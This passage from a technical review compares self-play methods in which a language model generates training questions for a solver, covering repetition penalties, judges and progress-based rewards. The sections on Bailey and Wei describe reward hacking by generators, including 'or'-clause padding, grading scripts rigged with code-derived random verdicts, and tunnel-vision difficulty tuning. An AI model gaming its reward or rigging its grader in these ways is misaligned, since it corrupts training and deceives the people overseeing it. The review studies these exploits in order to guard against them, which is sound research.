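Li, He and colleagues compare how questions are solved instead of how they are worded. A code-writing model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, translates each question into a short Python function that solves it, using neutral variable names instead of names like "apples" or "rabbits". A second model turns the function into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar programs get similar lists. The hens-and-rabbits question and the garage question would produce nearly the same function, so the cosine similarity of their embeddings would be close to 1,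 the value for embeddings that point in the same direction.

R-Diverse uses these similarities twice. They replace BLEU in the clustering within a batch, and they also feed a second penalty that compares each new question with a memory of questions from all earlier rounds. If m is the new question's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the memory and a is its average similarity to everything there, the second penalty is

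0.5 × max(0, m − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, a − 0.25)

The first term penalises copies of a particular old question, and the second penalises questions from areas that are already well covered. An exact copy has m = 1, so if its average similarity is 0.45, it loses 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35. This is a large deduction because the difficulty reward in R-Diverse is min(p, 1 − p), where p is the majority share, and cannot exceed 0.5. From the second round on, questions from the memory also make up 30% of the solver's training set, so that the solver keeps practising old skills as the questions change.

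In the R-Diverse paper, Qwen3-4B-Base trained with R-Diverse improved in mathematics in each of five rounds, rising from 42.58 to 52.59. With R-Zero, the same model peaked at 49.1 after three rounds, 1.6 points behind R-Diverse at that stage, and then fell to 42.9. The eight-billion-parameter model rose from 49.18 to 56.46 with R-Diverse.

The memory seems to have mattered more than the code-based comparison. The four-billion-parameter model scored 49.62, barely above R-Zero, without the memory penalty and the replayed questions, and 50.50 without the code-based comparison. Several of the other ablations differ by less than half a point, which is too little to rank them.

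Li, He and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare each new question with its three nearest neighbours in the memory. The proportion it labelled duplicates rose from 71% to 84% in R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% in R-Diverse. These levels probably overstate repetition, because GPT-4o had instructions to count two questions as duplicates if they merely share a core technique, such as modular arithmetic, and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. The test also isn't fully independent of R-Diverse's training, because the code embeddings that R-Diverse trains against also select the neighbours. The trends are more convincing, although R-Zero's rise may partly reflect its growing memory, which makes close neighbours easier to find. R-Diverse's figure fell even though its memory also grew.

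Code is an imperfect stand-in for a skill. Many number-theory questions ask for the smallest n with some property, and a Python function can solve nearly all of them by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on. Their code may look alike even if a person would need quite different ideas to solve them. Li, He and colleagues note that the method may not work for subjects that are hard to formalise, where there may be no sensible program to write.

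The code also hides flaws in a question. The prompt tells the code-writing model to infer the most likely meaning of an ambiguous or illogical question and write code for that, so a broken question gets a clean program and can count as new. One of the paper's examples of growing sophistication, a question from round five, defines n as "super-divisible" if φ(n), the number of integers from 1 to n that share no factor with n, leaves a prime remainder when divided by each divisor of n. No such number exists, because every n is divisible by 1, and division by 1 leaves remainder 0, which is not prime.

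### Novelty in the solver's own representations

In *OCNR* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Lee, Nam and colleagues attribute the decline of self-play to a generator that drifts towards problems the solver has already seen. OCNR adds a novelty reward to an existing loop and doesn't need a judge or a code-writing model. Before a language model answers a question, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. A small detector learns which regions of the hidden-state space contain questions the solver has trained on, and the generator gets a smaller reward for questions in those regions.

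Li and colleagues built their own version from the published description. They represent each question as a point by averaging the hidden states of the solver's last layer, and the detector uses a single centre in that space. The loop generates 20,000 candidates per round, twice the usual number, so that the detector can learn both from questions the solver trained on and from questions it did not. They update the detector once per round.

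A single centre retains very little information about old questions. It can show that a question is unlike the typical old one, but two old types on opposite sides of the centre may both look new. If the generator finds a new type and writes 44 versions of it in one batch, all 44 can count as novel until the detector's next update, and only a BLEU penalty, if the designer has kept one, would discourage them. An incoherent question could also score well, since it's unlikely to resemble anything in the training set.

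*OCNR* reports that the method prevents the collapse and lets models keep improving for many more rounds. Li and colleagues reran all of these methods in one framework and found a modest benefit. The table gives the best mathematics average over five rounds.

| Method | What it compares | With which questions | Qwen3-4B-Base | OctoThinker-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 46.17 | 24.90 |
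| R-Zero | Wording | Same batch | 49.10 | 28.25 |
| OCNR | Solver's hidden states | Earlier training questions | 49.57 | 28.12 |
| R-Diverse | Solution code | Same batch and earlier rounds | 49.82 | 28.61 |
| R-Quest without validity feedback | Type of exercise | Same batch | 50.27 | – |
| Full R-Quest | Type of exercise, plus validity | Same batch | 51.64 | 30.69 |

R-Diverse's lead over R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base is 3.5 points in its own paper but only 0.7 in Li and colleagues' rerun. They followed its published settings, but a reimplementation can miss details, and they were comparing R-Diverse with their own method. Gaps of half a point between single runs could easily be chance. Better repetition tests probably help, but the rerun gives no strong reason to prefer one over another.

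### When variety costs too much

Li and colleagues also doubled the number of comparisons in R-Quest from 8 to 16, and repetition fell further. In round four, for example, the five largest types went from 30.0% of the sample to 16.8%. But the solver did worse in every round than it had with 8 comparisons.

The pass probabilities show how much stricter the test becomes.

| Share of the batch that is the same type | Passes with K = 8 | Passes with K = 16 |
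|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% |
| 30% | 6% | 0.3% |

Li and colleagues suggest that the stricter test suppresses harder variants of familiar exercises as well as repeats. A solver that has learned to count simple arrangements may gain a lot from a version with an awkward extra condition, but the judge puts both in the same type. Suppose that such a variant earns a difficulty reward of 0.5, while questions of rare types earn 0.4. The variant loses its advantage once its type makes up 2.8% of the batch with K = 8, or 1.4% with K = 16.

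The judge's mistakes are another possible explanation. If the judge reports a false match in 3% of comparisons, a question with no real duplicate passes 78% of the time when K = 8 but only 61% when K = 16. These additional false rejections make the reward noisier for every question. Rechecking a few hundred rejections with a stronger model would show which explanation matters more.

Questions can be varied without becoming easier. In R-Diverse, Li, He and colleagues took 200 questions from each of five rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. In every round, the solver that the generator had trained against answered between 47.0% and 50.5% of the questions correctly. The solver from the end of round one scored 55.0% on the first set and 41.0% on the fifth, which suggests that the questions became harder. R-Diverse subtracts a graded penalty, so a question that resembles an old one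 can still receive some reward if its difficulty is right. R-Quest sets the reward to zero after one match. The graded penalty seems safer when the similarity measure is unreliable, but nobody has compared the two penalties using the same measure.

### Steering by the solver's mistakes

*Learning What to Practice* keeps R-Zero's reward, including its repetition penalty, but adds guidance on what to write about, whereas the tests above cover only what to avoid. After each round of solver training, its method, DiagEvo, pairs an attempt that matched the pseudo-label with one that didn't. A separate language model, the diagnostician, finds the earliest point where the two lines of reasoning differ and describes the cause in general terms, without the question's numbers. A memory stores these causes, groups them by skill and counts how often each one recurs.

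In the next round, the generator writes some questions freely and aims the others at a stored cause, choosing causes in proportion to their counts. The proportion of free questions is

1 / (1 + z/k)

where z is the number of failures counted under active causes, divided by the number in round one, and k is a constant that the designer sets. With k = 1, half of the questions in round two are free. If the count later falls to a quarter of its first-round level, the free proportion rises to 80%. A cause stops being active once the solver's answers to questions about it mostly agree, and new failures can reactivate it. Where possible, the prompt combines an active cause with a mastered one from the same skill, which adds further variety.

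On Qwen3-4B-Base, DiagEvo averaged 68.3 over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 60.6 for R-Zero in the same evaluation and 53.0 for the untrained model. On the eight-billion-parameter model, DiagEvo scored 72.3 and R-Zero 67.8. These averages exclude the AIME competition problems, so they are not comparable with the R-Quest figures. DiagEvo's scores are means of three runs, and the spread on most benchmarks was under one point, so the gap is unlikely to be noise. The whole gap can't be attributed to variety, because DiagEvo also adds an outside model and a stricter filter. Using a diagnostician with 235 billion parameters instead of the default four billion added only one point.

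The pseudo-label is again the weak point. If the majority answer is wrong, the attempt that disagreed may be correct, and the diagnostician then records sound reasoning as an error to correct through practice. *Learning What to Practice* acknowledges that the comparison does not verify correctness. A cause can also count as mastered because the solver has become consistently wrong.

Steering can also concentrate the questions instead of spreading them, because a cause with many failures attracts more questions, which can produce more failures. If the questions about a cause tend to be ambiguous, the solver's answers may never agree enough to retire it. DiagEvo's filter offers some protection by dropping questions whose two most common answers have similar numbers of votes, so these questions can't add failures to the memory. If the filter required the leading answer to have at least twice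 as many votes as the runner-up, for example, it would remove five–five and six–four splits but keep seven–three splits. A question on which the solver chose between two answers at random would then still get through about a quarter of the time.

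## Questions that are valid but useless

Consider the question "Start with 7. Multiply by 13, subtract 58, double the result, add 19, and repeat these four steps ten times. What number do you get?" It has exactly one answer, which a program can check. Changing the number of repetitions moves the solve rate to almost any value, including the one that earns the highest reward. But practice on this question improves little except long arithmetic. The checks described so far would accept it because none of them measures whether the solver improves. A repetition test would reject it only if the batch contained many similar questions.

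*CasePlay* reports that when SPICE generated questions from medical documents, 31.3% of those at the ideal difficulty, which the solver got right half the time, scored 0.6 or less on a quality rubric. Some of these questions may be badly formed, so the share that is valid but useless by that rubric could be lower.

### Theorems that only look hard

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a generator long enough that it drifted towards useless questions. They used Lean, a language in which theorems and proofs are both code. Lean's compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows, so the solver never trains on a wrong pseudo-label.

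The aim was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the solver gets no reward from a theorem it never proves, so for each unproved target the generator writes a simpler, related theorem as a stepping stone. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every generated theorem.

When the generator's reward depended only on difficulty, over 80% of its theorems eventually had "or" in the conclusion, compared with under 10% of the targets. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of the average target's conclusion. The solver could prove more of the generated theorems than before, but this extra practice did not help it prove more targets.

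Adding "or" clauses to a theorem's conclusion may raise the generator's reward. For example, "If n is even, then n² is divisible by 4" is easy to prove. "If n is even, then n + 3 is prime, or n² is divisible by 4, or n is a multiple of 6" is also true, because only one clause has to be true. Adding clauses can't make a provable theorem unprovable, so the generator doesn't risk the zero reward for impossible questions. But the solver may waste attempts on a wrong clause, which lowers its solve rate and raises the generator's reward.

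Lean doesn't exclude every ill-posed question either. If a theorem's premises contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and the compiler accepts the proof. If the contradiction is hard to find, a nonsensical theorem could therefore have a solve rate that earns a high reward.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) also start from the observation that generators tend to write artificially complex theorems that are not fundamental. They model mathematics as a graph of theorems and propose a measure of how widely the generated theorems spread across it. Under their assumptions, the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially if the graph is well connected.

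### Multiplying difficulty by quality

Bailey and colleagues call their method Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS). It adds a judge, the Guide, which compares each generated theorem with its target. The generator, solver and Guide all start from the same seven-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. The generator's reward is

R_solve × R_guide

R_solve is the *Absolute Zero* reward (1 minus the solve rate), except that it is also 0 if the solve rate is among the highest 30% in the batch.

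The Guide gives three scores. Relevance runs from 0 to 5, where 5 means that the new theorem would make the target much easier to prove. Complexity runs from 0, for a single clear conclusion, to 4, for a tangle of unrelated clauses. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 if it doesn't. If complexity is 3 or 4, R_guide is 0. Otherwise,

R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

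The highest possible score is 8. The score is the product of its two parts, rather than a sum as in RISE, so a theorem with several unrelated "or" clauses scores zero no matter how difficult it is.

The rubric still gives a lot of credit for neatness. A tidy theorem that has nothing to do with the target gets 1 for relevance and 3 for form, a total of 4. If the solver proves it once in eight attempts, its reward is 4 × 0.875 = 3.5. A tidy and directly useful theorem gets 4 + 3 = 7, but if the solver proves it in half of its attempts, its reward is also 3.5. A designer who cares mainly about relevance could multiply by the relevance score instead of adding it.

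Bailey and colleagues tuned the Guide's rubric by hand, reading the generator's output during a long trial run and adding penalties for the flaws they found. The low share of "or" conclusions under SGS therefore shows that the generator followed the rubric, which penalises such conclusions, but not that its theorems were useful. The rubric also has no item for contradictory premises, and a new kind of useless theorem might need a new item.

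### What each part of the method contributes

Bailey and colleagues measured the share of targets the solver had proved at least once, then fitted an S-shaped curve to estimate where this share would level off with unlimited training. The table shows what they changed in each version and the estimated final share.

| Version | Generator sees an unproved target | Generator trains | Guide | Estimated final share |
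|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Yes | Yes | Yes | 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | Yes | No | 65.5% |
| Frozen generator | Yes | No | No | Below "No Guide", above the baseline |
| No target | No | Yes | No | No better than the baseline |
| Reinforcement learning alone (baseline) | – | – | – | About 60% |

SGS's headline result is a final share of theorems proved about 7 percentage points above that of reinforcement learning alone, but part of this gap is a forecast. After four million generations (outputs sampled from a model), reinforcement learning alone had proved 59.5% of the theorems, leaving 1,346 unproved. After eight million generations, SGS had proved almost 10% of those 1,346. Even if SGS also proved everything the baseline did, its total would be about 63.5%, or 4 points more, with twice as many generations. The other 3 points depend on the fitted curves.

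Showing the generator an unproved target seems to matter most. The "No Guide" and "No target" versions both reward difficulty alone, but they differ by around 5 points. Without a target, the generator wrote many theorems that were suitably hard for the solver but that Bailey and colleagues called "completely useless" for proving more targets.

The Guide adds only 1.6 points to the estimated final share. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve to random halves of the data, that estimate had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the Guide's gain could be due to fitting error alone. The version with the Guide was ahead throughout training, which is better evidence that the Guide helps. The collapse into "or" conclusions can't explain all of that lead, because it became severe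 only after about four million generations. The Guide's preference for relevant theorems is a plausible additional cause.

Freezing the generator prevents it from exploiting its reward, but the solver soon learns to prove the theorems that a fixed generator can write. The solver then runs out of useful practice, and training reverts to ordinary reinforcement learning. A generator that drifted into writing convoluted theorems still helped the solver more than a frozen one.

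The solver's training method also affects the generator. SGS trains the solver only on correct proofs of theorems that it proves in at most half of its attempts. When Bailey and colleagues replaced this with CISPO, which compares attempts within a group as GRPO does, the solver's attempts became nearly identical. Most solve rates then became 0 or 1, where the generator gets no reward, and the final result was essentially the same as CISPO without a generator.

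The seven-billion-parameter solver eventually proved more of the target theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters. But it made about 1,600 attempts per theorem over 200 rounds, compared with the larger model's four, and it trained on the same theorems. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the smaller model would do on theorems it had never seen.

### A generator that sets its own odds

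In an appendix, Wei and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable generator can defeat any reward based on the solve rate. More self-play in chess or Go produces better players, because a player can win only by playing better. A generator can instead earn its maximum reward with tasks that teach the solver nothing. Their argument needs four premises:

1. The generator's average reward is highest at some solve rate strictly between 0 and 1 (around 0.2 for their reward).
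2. The generator can write a task that the solver passes at that rate, whatever the solver has learned.
3. Training continues until the generator finds such tasks.
4. The solver's success on these tasks doesn't depend on skill, so practising them teaches it nothing.

If all four hold, the generator cannot earn more reward by writing anything else, and the solver stops improving. Wei and colleagues call this a dominant strategy.

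Their case for the second premise is a series of tricks the generator could use. If it writes the tests that grade each repair, it can include one that passes at random one time in five. A designer could catch this by running the test twice on the same code. To avoid that, the generator could calculate the "random" result from the text of the submitted code, so that the same code always gets the same result but different repairs get unrelated ones. If the original, unbroken program has to pass, the generator can add an exception for it.

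If the generator cannot change the tests, it can plant a fault that occurs at random and scramble the whole program so thoroughly that the solver cannot find it. The solver can then do no better than leave the code alone. Wei and colleagues admit that this version isn't strictly dominant, because the solver could still make things worse, though it has no incentive to.

Their own system does not fully prevent these tricks. It restores the original test files before grading, but the generator writes the script that runs the tests and the program that reads the results. A generator could in principle hide the random verdict in either one, although it would also have to pass the validity checks.

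### A generator that turns one dial

The other strategy in the appendix does not require control over grading. A tunnel-vision generator finds one feature that changes the difficulty and adjusts only that. Wei and colleagues give the example of long multiplication, where the generator uses longer numbers as the solver improves. No solver can multiply numbers of unlimited length, so some length always gives the best solve rate.

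Chaining moderately hard steps has the same effect. If a solver gets each step right 90% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes a 13-step chain about 25% of the time. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, the generator can bring the success rate back down to about 26% by chaining 134 steps.

The solver does learn something here, since 99% is a real improvement on 90%, but the generator never has to ask about any other skill. The argument assumes that one way of adjusting difficulty works for every solver, that the solver cannot master every setting, and that the reward does not favour variety. A good repetition test weakens the last assumption. R-Quest's judge, for instance, ignores changes in numbers, so it should treat multiplications of different lengths as the same exercise. Chains built from varied steps would be harder to recognise as repetition.

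### What Wei and colleagues observed

In their appendix, Wei and colleagues argue theoretically about what an ideal generator would do. They do not report a generator that used either strategy, and their experiments went wrong in other ways.

When the generator was told only to introduce bugs, it mostly made one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. These bugs were too trivial to teach the solver much. The solver did better when the generator was told to remove large pieces of code, and better still when some of the instructions were to undo past changes from the project's history.

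Having the generator describe its bugs in ordinary language also failed. The descriptions copied the tests, made little sense and converged on the same patterns. Restricting training to 23 code repositories that also appear in the benchmarks worked no better than training on a larger set of other repositories, probably because 23 offered too little variety.

All of the main runs lasted 150 training steps. Wei and colleagues could not extend training further because the model began to produce gibberish, for reasons they could not identify. The absence of the two strategies is therefore weak evidence that they would not appear in a longer run.

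The drift that Bailey and colleagues saw resembles the tunnel-vision strategy. A generator could adjust difficulty by changing the number of clauses in a conclusion, and theirs came to rely heavily on this method. But they did not test whether it added clauses in response to the solver's progress, as the argument implies it would.

### Where the assumptions fail

How much of the argument applies to a particular loop depends mostly on who controls the grading.

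| What decides whether an answer is right | Can the generator fix the odds? | Can it turn one dial? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or scripts that the generator writes | Yes, even if repeated runs agree | Yes |
| A fixed answer key | Only with questions that the solver must guess | Yes |
| A deterministic program that the designer runs | Only with outputs that the solver cannot work out | Yes |
| A proof checker such as Lean | Rarely, because a guess is seldom a proof | Yes |

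A fixed answer key stops the generator from changing the verdict after seeing the answer, but the solver can still match the key by guessing. With four equally plausible options, guesses succeed 25% of the time, which is almost exactly the success rate at which the *Absolute Zero* reward peaks with eight attempts. The rate stays there only if the keys vary unpredictably, because the solver would soon learn to choose the first option if it were always the key.

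Determinism helps only if the designer also controls the checker, because a checker that calculates its verdict from the text of the answer is deterministic too. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), as in the deduction tasks of *Absolute Zero*, a fixed environment runs the generator's program to obtain the correct output, so the generator can't make a correct answer fail. A calculation too long for the solver to follow still leaves it guessing, but a better solver might follow it, so it is false that the odds stay the same whatever the solver learns.

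Wei and colleagues also note that even a superintelligent generator may not find these strategies if it is unaware of its situation. They tell the generator in its prompts that its bugs will train a bug-fixing AI system, but they leave out the reward formula. This limits deliberate exploitation but gives less protection against accidental discovery, because reinforcement learning makes any high-reward output more likely, whether or not the model was given the formula.

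Training is more likely to discover a strategy by accident if partial versions of it are also rewarded. A verdict calculated from the submitted code needs several parts that work together. Scrambling the program without the hidden random fault probably just makes the task impossible, which is penalized. Training can reach the tunnel-vision strategy through many small improvements, because an extra clause, digit or step can raise the reward immediately. This strategy is therefore the more urgent problem for current loops, though a generator that can reason about its own training might find the other one directly.

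### Short training or a judge

Wei and colleagues recommend limiting self-play. They want the generator to stay close to its initial instructions and work from large, varied collections of real code or documents. It can still learn to pass the validity checks and judge difficulty roughly, but training should stop well before it finds its best strategy.

Their system improved within 150 steps, gaining 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software problems. It also stayed ahead of a model trained on human-written problem descriptions and tests. A short run can therefore work, but they didn't test whether a longer one would do worse.

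Two experiments are evidence against limiting the generator too much. Wei and colleagues found that a solver trained only on bugs saved from earlier runs did worse than one whose generator kept changing. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, a frozen generator did worse than even the generator without a Guide.

Bailey and colleagues instead train for a long time and rely on the Guide to keep the questions useful. SGS generated more than six billion tokens, and the solver was still proving new targets late in the run. But much of SGS's gain came from showing the generator real, unproved theorems, which is close to Wei and colleagues' advice to work from real data. The two groups disagree mainly about how long to train.

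### Anchoring questions in real problems

Other methods show the generator human-written problems but don't require each new question to help with a particular target. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds such examples to R-Zero. Its method, R-Few, uses 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions from the web (about 2,300 or 11,600). Each prompt to the generator includes zero to five of them, chosen at random. The solver also trains on the human questions.

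Yu and colleagues found that R-Zero's questions first became more alike and then much longer. Their measure of variety, based on pairs of neighbouring words, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It rose again only as the questions grew excessively long, and longer text naturally contains more distinct word pairs. R-Few's questions stayed stable in length and variety.

Both methods' questions became harder for a fixed model. Yu and colleagues attribute R-Zero's increase in difficulty mainly to longer questions rather than deeper reasoning. This explanation is plausible but untested. A direct test would have another model remove the unnecessary text, then check whether the questions were still as hard for the fixed model.

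On nine mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks, the eight-billion-parameter model averaged 49.9 before training and 53.7 after training with R-Zero. With R-Few, it averaged 55.1 using 1% of the human questions and 56.7 using 5%. A model trained on the whole human collection averaged 56.0.

These results do not show how much of the gain came from the anchors. R-Few also gives the generator a supervised warm-up, changes how it selects training questions and trains the solver on human data. Yu and colleagues removed the warm-up, the selection and the generator's training one at a time, but they never removed only the human examples. They write that leaving the generator untrained lowered the mathematics score by 1.9 points, but their table shows a drop from 71.0 to 68.0. The paper also describes a term that rewards similarity to the human questions, but neither the reward formula nor the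 algorithm includes it.

D²Evo, from Zhang and colleagues, chooses its anchors more carefully, favouring real problems that are moderately difficult for the current solver. The table shows the average mathematics score after each round. The R-Zero scores come from the same group's rerun.

| Model and method | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Zero | 43.87 | 47.17 | 46.83 | 46.91 |
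| Qwen3-4B-Base, D²Evo | 43.87 | 48.46 | 49.58 | 51.35 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, R-Zero | 47.24 | 51.87 | 51.27 | 50.41 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, D²Evo | 47.24 | 52.50 | 53.88 | 55.32 |

D²Evo used fewer than 2,000 real problems for each model and scored higher than ordinary reinforcement learning on 19,000 real problems, which reached 49.28 and 52.70.

The solver evidently learned something from the generated questions, because its final scores fell to 48.71 and 53.55 when Zhang and colleagues trained it on the anchors alone. This comparison tests usefulness more directly than any measure of the questions themselves, but it doesn't show which questions helped.

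Zhang and colleagues also report that the questions became more reliable. The solver's majority answer agreed with GPT-5.2's on 33.7% of the questions written by the untrained four-billion-parameter model and on 76.5% of those written by the third-round generator. The questions became harder for the untrained model between the first and third rounds, so easier questions alone don't explain the rise. But agreement only measures whether the answers are right, so it doesn't show that the questions are useful.

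GPT-5.2 also checked the pseudo-labels during D²Evo's training, but not during R-Zero's. Zhang and colleagues compared medium-difficulty anchors with random ones but did not test the complete method without anchors. The gap between D²Evo and R-Zero may therefore be due as much to better labels as to better questions.

*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) evaluates anchoring in a setting where tests, not pseudo-labels, grade the repairs. Tests can confirm that a bug breaks a program but not that a programmer would make that mistake, so the generator can drift towards unrealistic bugs. The method rewards bugs that resemble a small reference set and also trains the solver on the reference bugs. The average repair rate was about 36%, 7.0 points higher than with standard self-play.

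Anchoring produced a gain of 11 points on bugs written by language models and 3.4 points on human bugs. It therefore helped less where realism matters most, though the solver already repaired nearly half of the human bugs before the change. The reference bugs came from the same kinds of sources as the test bugs, so the gain would probably be smaller on bugs from other sources.

With an anchor, unlike with an unproved target, a generator can also imitate the style and difficulty of real problems without helping the solver do anything it can't already do. In SGS, the Guide judges whether a question will help, but it stays frozen while the kind of question that would help changes. Bailey and colleagues expect a frozen Guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems. They suggest training it on the solver's own history, with high scores for generated theorems that soon led to a proof of their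 target.

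## Rewarding the solver's improvement instead of its uncertainty

A solve rate carries no information about what the solver gains from practising a question. A designer can base the reward on that gain instead. The program trains the solver on a question, or predicts the effect of doing so, and rewards the generator for the change in the solver's performance on other problems. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) defines this change, called learning progress, as

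m(θ′) − m(θ)

where θ and θ′ are the solver's weights before and after an update and m is a measure of performance. Over a run, these changes add up to the total improvement, so a generator gains nothing by damaging the solver and then repairing it.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that an exploring agent should be rewarded for improving its predictions, not for making errors. If errors earned the reward, an agent would earn the most by watching random noise, which it can never learn to predict. In a 2007 paper, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner applied the idea to a robot dog. Their program sorted the robot's experiences into regions and favoured activities in regions where prediction errors were falling fastest.

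When the reward is the solver's improvement, a question about a coin flip gets no reward on average, because practising it makes the solver no better at anything else. Questions that are far too hard for the solver, or that it has already mastered, also get no reward. The designer doesn't need a separate rule for each case, but does need a set of problems on which to measure progress. A question that teaches a skill those problems don't test gets no reward either.

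### Training copies of the solver

*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) measures the solver's progress directly. In its method, SOAR, the generator and the solver (the teacher and the student in the paper) both start as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with three billion parameters. SOAR measures progress on competition problems that this model failed in all 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes little headway on such problems. One collection, MATH, supplied 719 of them, and SOAR uses 359 to compute rewards and 360 for the final test.

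Each step of generator training works as follows:

1. The generator writes 256 questions with answers, without seeing any reference problem. A program divides them into four sets of 64.
2. For each set, four copies of the solver train on it for ten updates.
3. Each copy answers 64 problems drawn from the reference. The reward for the set is the copies' average accuracy minus the solver's accuracy before this training.
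4. All 64 questions in the set receive that same reward, and the solver returns to its earlier weights.

If the average reward over three steps exceeds one percentage point, a trained copy replaces the solver, and later questions have to improve this new solver. In one run, the reward rose until the first replacement at around step 27, fell because the new solver was harder to improve, and rose again until a second replacement at around step 86.

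The subtraction in the third item has no effect on the generator's update. SOAR uses a method related to GRPO that compares each reward with the average of the others in its group, and all four sets share the same earlier accuracy, so that accuracy cancels out. The subtraction matters only for deciding on promotions. SOAR also doesn't penalize malformed outputs. It discards them and samples again, which worked better than a format reward.

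### How many test questions a one-point gain requires

Small gains are hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose a designer wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of d, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of test questions needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / d²

where v is the variance that each question contributes to the measured difference. For a one-point gain, d is 0.01.

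If the solver's accuracy rises from 50% to 51% and the designer tests it on different questions before and after, v is about 0.5. Using the same questions both times reduces v, because only questions whose result changes add noise. If 6% of the questions go from wrong to right and 5% go from right to wrong, v is about 0.11.

| Test | v | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, accuracy from 50% to 51% | 0.50 | 39,000 |
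| Same questions, 6% newly right and 5% newly wrong | 0.11 | 8,600 |
| Same questions, 1.5% newly right and 0.5% newly wrong | 0.02 | 1,600 |

The last row resembles SOAR's situation. When the solver fails nearly every reference problem, few results can change by chance, so a small gain is easier to detect. This is a practical reason to use hard reference problems, even if solving them isn't the goal.

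SOAR's 64 test questions are still far fewer than 1,600. In the second row's situation, a test of 64 questions would show no gain about half the time, and a loss about a third of the time, even though the true gain is one point. Reinforcement learning can tolerate this to some extent, because it averages over many steps and no single reward has to be significant. Two copies trained on the same set can also turn out differently, and more test questions would not remove that noise, so SOAR trains four copies.

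Sharing one reward among 64 questions makes it hard to remove individual bad ones. If each question contributes equally to a one-point gain, replacing a useful question with a useless one lowers the set's reward by about 0.016 points, which is far less than the reward's smallest possible step of 0.4 points (one extra success among 256 answers). One question sampled at promotion points asks for x in an equation with two unknowns and gives the answer as 3. Such a question gets full reward if the other 63 improve the solver.

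### Measured progress against a difficulty reward

Sundaram and colleagues also trained generators with the *Absolute Zero* difficulty reward. They then trained fresh solvers on each generator's questions together with the hard problems. Their main measure is the share of held-out hard problems that a solver gets right at least once in 32 attempts. On MATH, training on the hard problems alone gave 9.6%. Adding questions from the difficulty-reward generators raised this to 14.1%, and adding those from the progress-reward generators raised it to 19.1%. On HARP, another collection of competition problems, the three figures were 8.2%, 9.6% and 11.2%.

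The advantage over the difficulty reward is less certain than these averages suggest. There were only three difficulty-reward generators. One produced questions that led to little or no progress, while some of the others worked very well. The standard deviation on MATH was 7.5 points for the difficulty reward and 3.7 for the progress reward. If each generator counts as one observation, the gap between the two rewards on either collection is about as large as its standard error.

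The comparison also leaves out two things that help a difficulty reward in practice. To match SOAR, each question received the average difficulty reward of its set of 64, although a difficulty reward can score every question separately. And the formula contained no repetition penalty, which accounted for most of the generator's benefit in R-Zero. The questions did become much more alike. Sundaram and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, roughly the number of distinct questions in a sample of 128:

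| Source of the questions | Well posed | Correct answer supplied | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 53.6% | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| Difficulty reward | 63.5% | 55.5% | 10.8 |
| Progress reward | 70.0% | 36.5% | 32.0 to 34.7 |
| Sets that led to a promotion | 64.6% | 32.8% | 28.3 |

The experiment therefore suggests that rewarding measured progress works better than a difficulty reward that does nothing to prevent repetition. It does not show whether a difficulty reward with a good repetition test would do as well with much less compute.

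The middle two columns are Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgments. The conference version of *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* says that structure and well-posedness matter more for learning than correct solutions. The table partly supports this, because questions with mostly wrong answers clearly can help, and the generators with the most correct answers did worse. But the promoted sets were hardly better posed than the difficulty-reward questions, so variety explains the difference between those two more easily than well-posedness does. Correcting the wrong answers and training again on the same questions would show how much correctness matters.

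Wrong answers may also do less harm in SOAR than in R-Zero, where a wrong pseudo-label strengthens a mistake that the solver already favours. If SOAR's solver never gives the answer that the generator supplied, all its attempts earn about the same reward and training changes little. However, the generator and solver are copies of one model, so they will sometimes make the same mistake. The difficulty reward gives nothing for questions where the solver never gives the supplied answer, which probably explains why generators trained with that reward supplied more correct answers.

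SOAR takes a lot of computing. Each step requires sixteen short training runs, and a full run occupied 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours. Sundaram and colleagues tested whether extra computing alone would help by giving the solver four times as many attempts at the hard problems. The solver reached 12.4% on MATH, but this test used far less computing than SOAR. Adding 128 ordinary human-written MATH problems gave 21.8%, better than any of the generated questions, so SOAR makes most sense when nobody has suitable easier problems.

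### Predicting progress from a gradient

*CompassPlay* (2026) avoids the training runs by using gradients to estimate which way training on a question would move the solver's weights. The solver's loss on a solution is high when the solver assigns it a low probability. The gradient lists how quickly that loss would change as each weight changes, and training on the solution moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient.

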